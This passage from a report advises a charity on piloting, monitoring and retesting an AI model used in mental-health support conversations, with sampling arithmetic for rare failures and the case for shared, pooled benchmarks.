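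Volunteers may also start to approve drafts without reading them carefully. The organisation could measure how often this happens by occasionally inserting a bad draft and intercepting it if a volunteer approves it.

If the pilot covers 2,000 conversations, the charity is almost certain to see a failure that occurs once in 200 conversations, but has only an 18% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. It should set strict rules for stopping the pilot, because even one very serious failure in a pilot of this size suggests that such failures may not be rare.

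A pilot is unlikely to show whether users' mental health has improved. Stanford HAI notes that mental health research relies on outcomes that are hard to measure, such as people's own ratings of depression, and that even hospital admissions depend partly on social circumstances. The charity can more realistically measure whether the model detected signs of risk, whether a volunteer took over when needed, and how long the person waited. With consent, it can also ask users how they felt about the conversation.

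### Monitoring and retesting

After launch, the charity should read every conversation that its software flags and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal problems that the software missed. The audit of the Ash app didn't include such a sample.

If the charity reads 300 random conversations a month for a year and finds no failures in the 3,600, the highest plausible failure rate falls to about 0.08%. This works only if the service stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the charity reads only 900 conversations from each version, and the limit is about 0.33%. Older conversations are still informative, but they are evidence about a different model.

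Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* also warns that a system that passed a test last month may behave differently today. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) recommends robust monitoring for systems that can change after purchase. The charity should ask for a fixed, dated version of the model and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. It can then repeat its 300 conversations on the replacement before any user encounters it.

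The charity should also repeat its tests after changing its own instructions or filter, since one added sentence can affect every reply. The new test should include scenarios that caused trouble in the pilot, but the charity should score them separately because they exaggerate progress, as OpenAI's tests built from past failures do.

Sampling alone is a slow way to detect a bad update. If the failure rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance of finding at least one failure in a month's 300 sampled conversations would rise from 26% to 78%. Finding one failure or none would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the service had become worse. Testing before the switch is much safer, because at 50,000 conversations a month, about 200 more people would have experienced a failure by the end of that month.

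### What small organisations can't do alone

Few charities have 50,000 conversations a month. A charity with 500 a month would need five years to collect 30,000, and its supplier would have replaced the model many times by then. The charity might be able to afford one careful test of 300 conversations, but not the same test on six models, each at several settings.

The UK AI Security Institute also summarises advice from France's institute that evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise should first work out which decision the test will inform. A small charity, for example, could test only the two models it can afford, on suicide risk and handovers, and leave out requests for weapons instructions.

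Shared tests are usually better evidence about differences between models than an organisation's own tests. Few small organisations could manage the 1,050 conversations per model that the earlier comparison required, whereas a published test spreads the work over everyone who uses it. Stanford HAI describes benchmarks as simplifications that still provide a standard way to compare models. Charities that each wrote their own test would have no such standard.

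Shared tests are also better for dangers that an organisation hasn't met yet. Transluce's clinical working group included people from Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line, an organisation whose experience is probably close to what the charity needs. Such a group will know about situations that a small team of volunteers has never seen. For example, a charity that has never dealt with someone in a manic episode would struggle to write a realistic test of how a model responds to such a person.

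A shared test can't rule out very rare failures. Transluce's evaluation used about 650 conversations per model variant, so even a perfect result would leave a failure rate of nearly 0.5% possible on that test. Ten charities using the same model with similar instructions and filters could each run 300 different conversations and pool the results. If none of them found a failure, the highest failure rate still possible would fall to 0.1%, and each charity would have done no more work than if it had tested alone.
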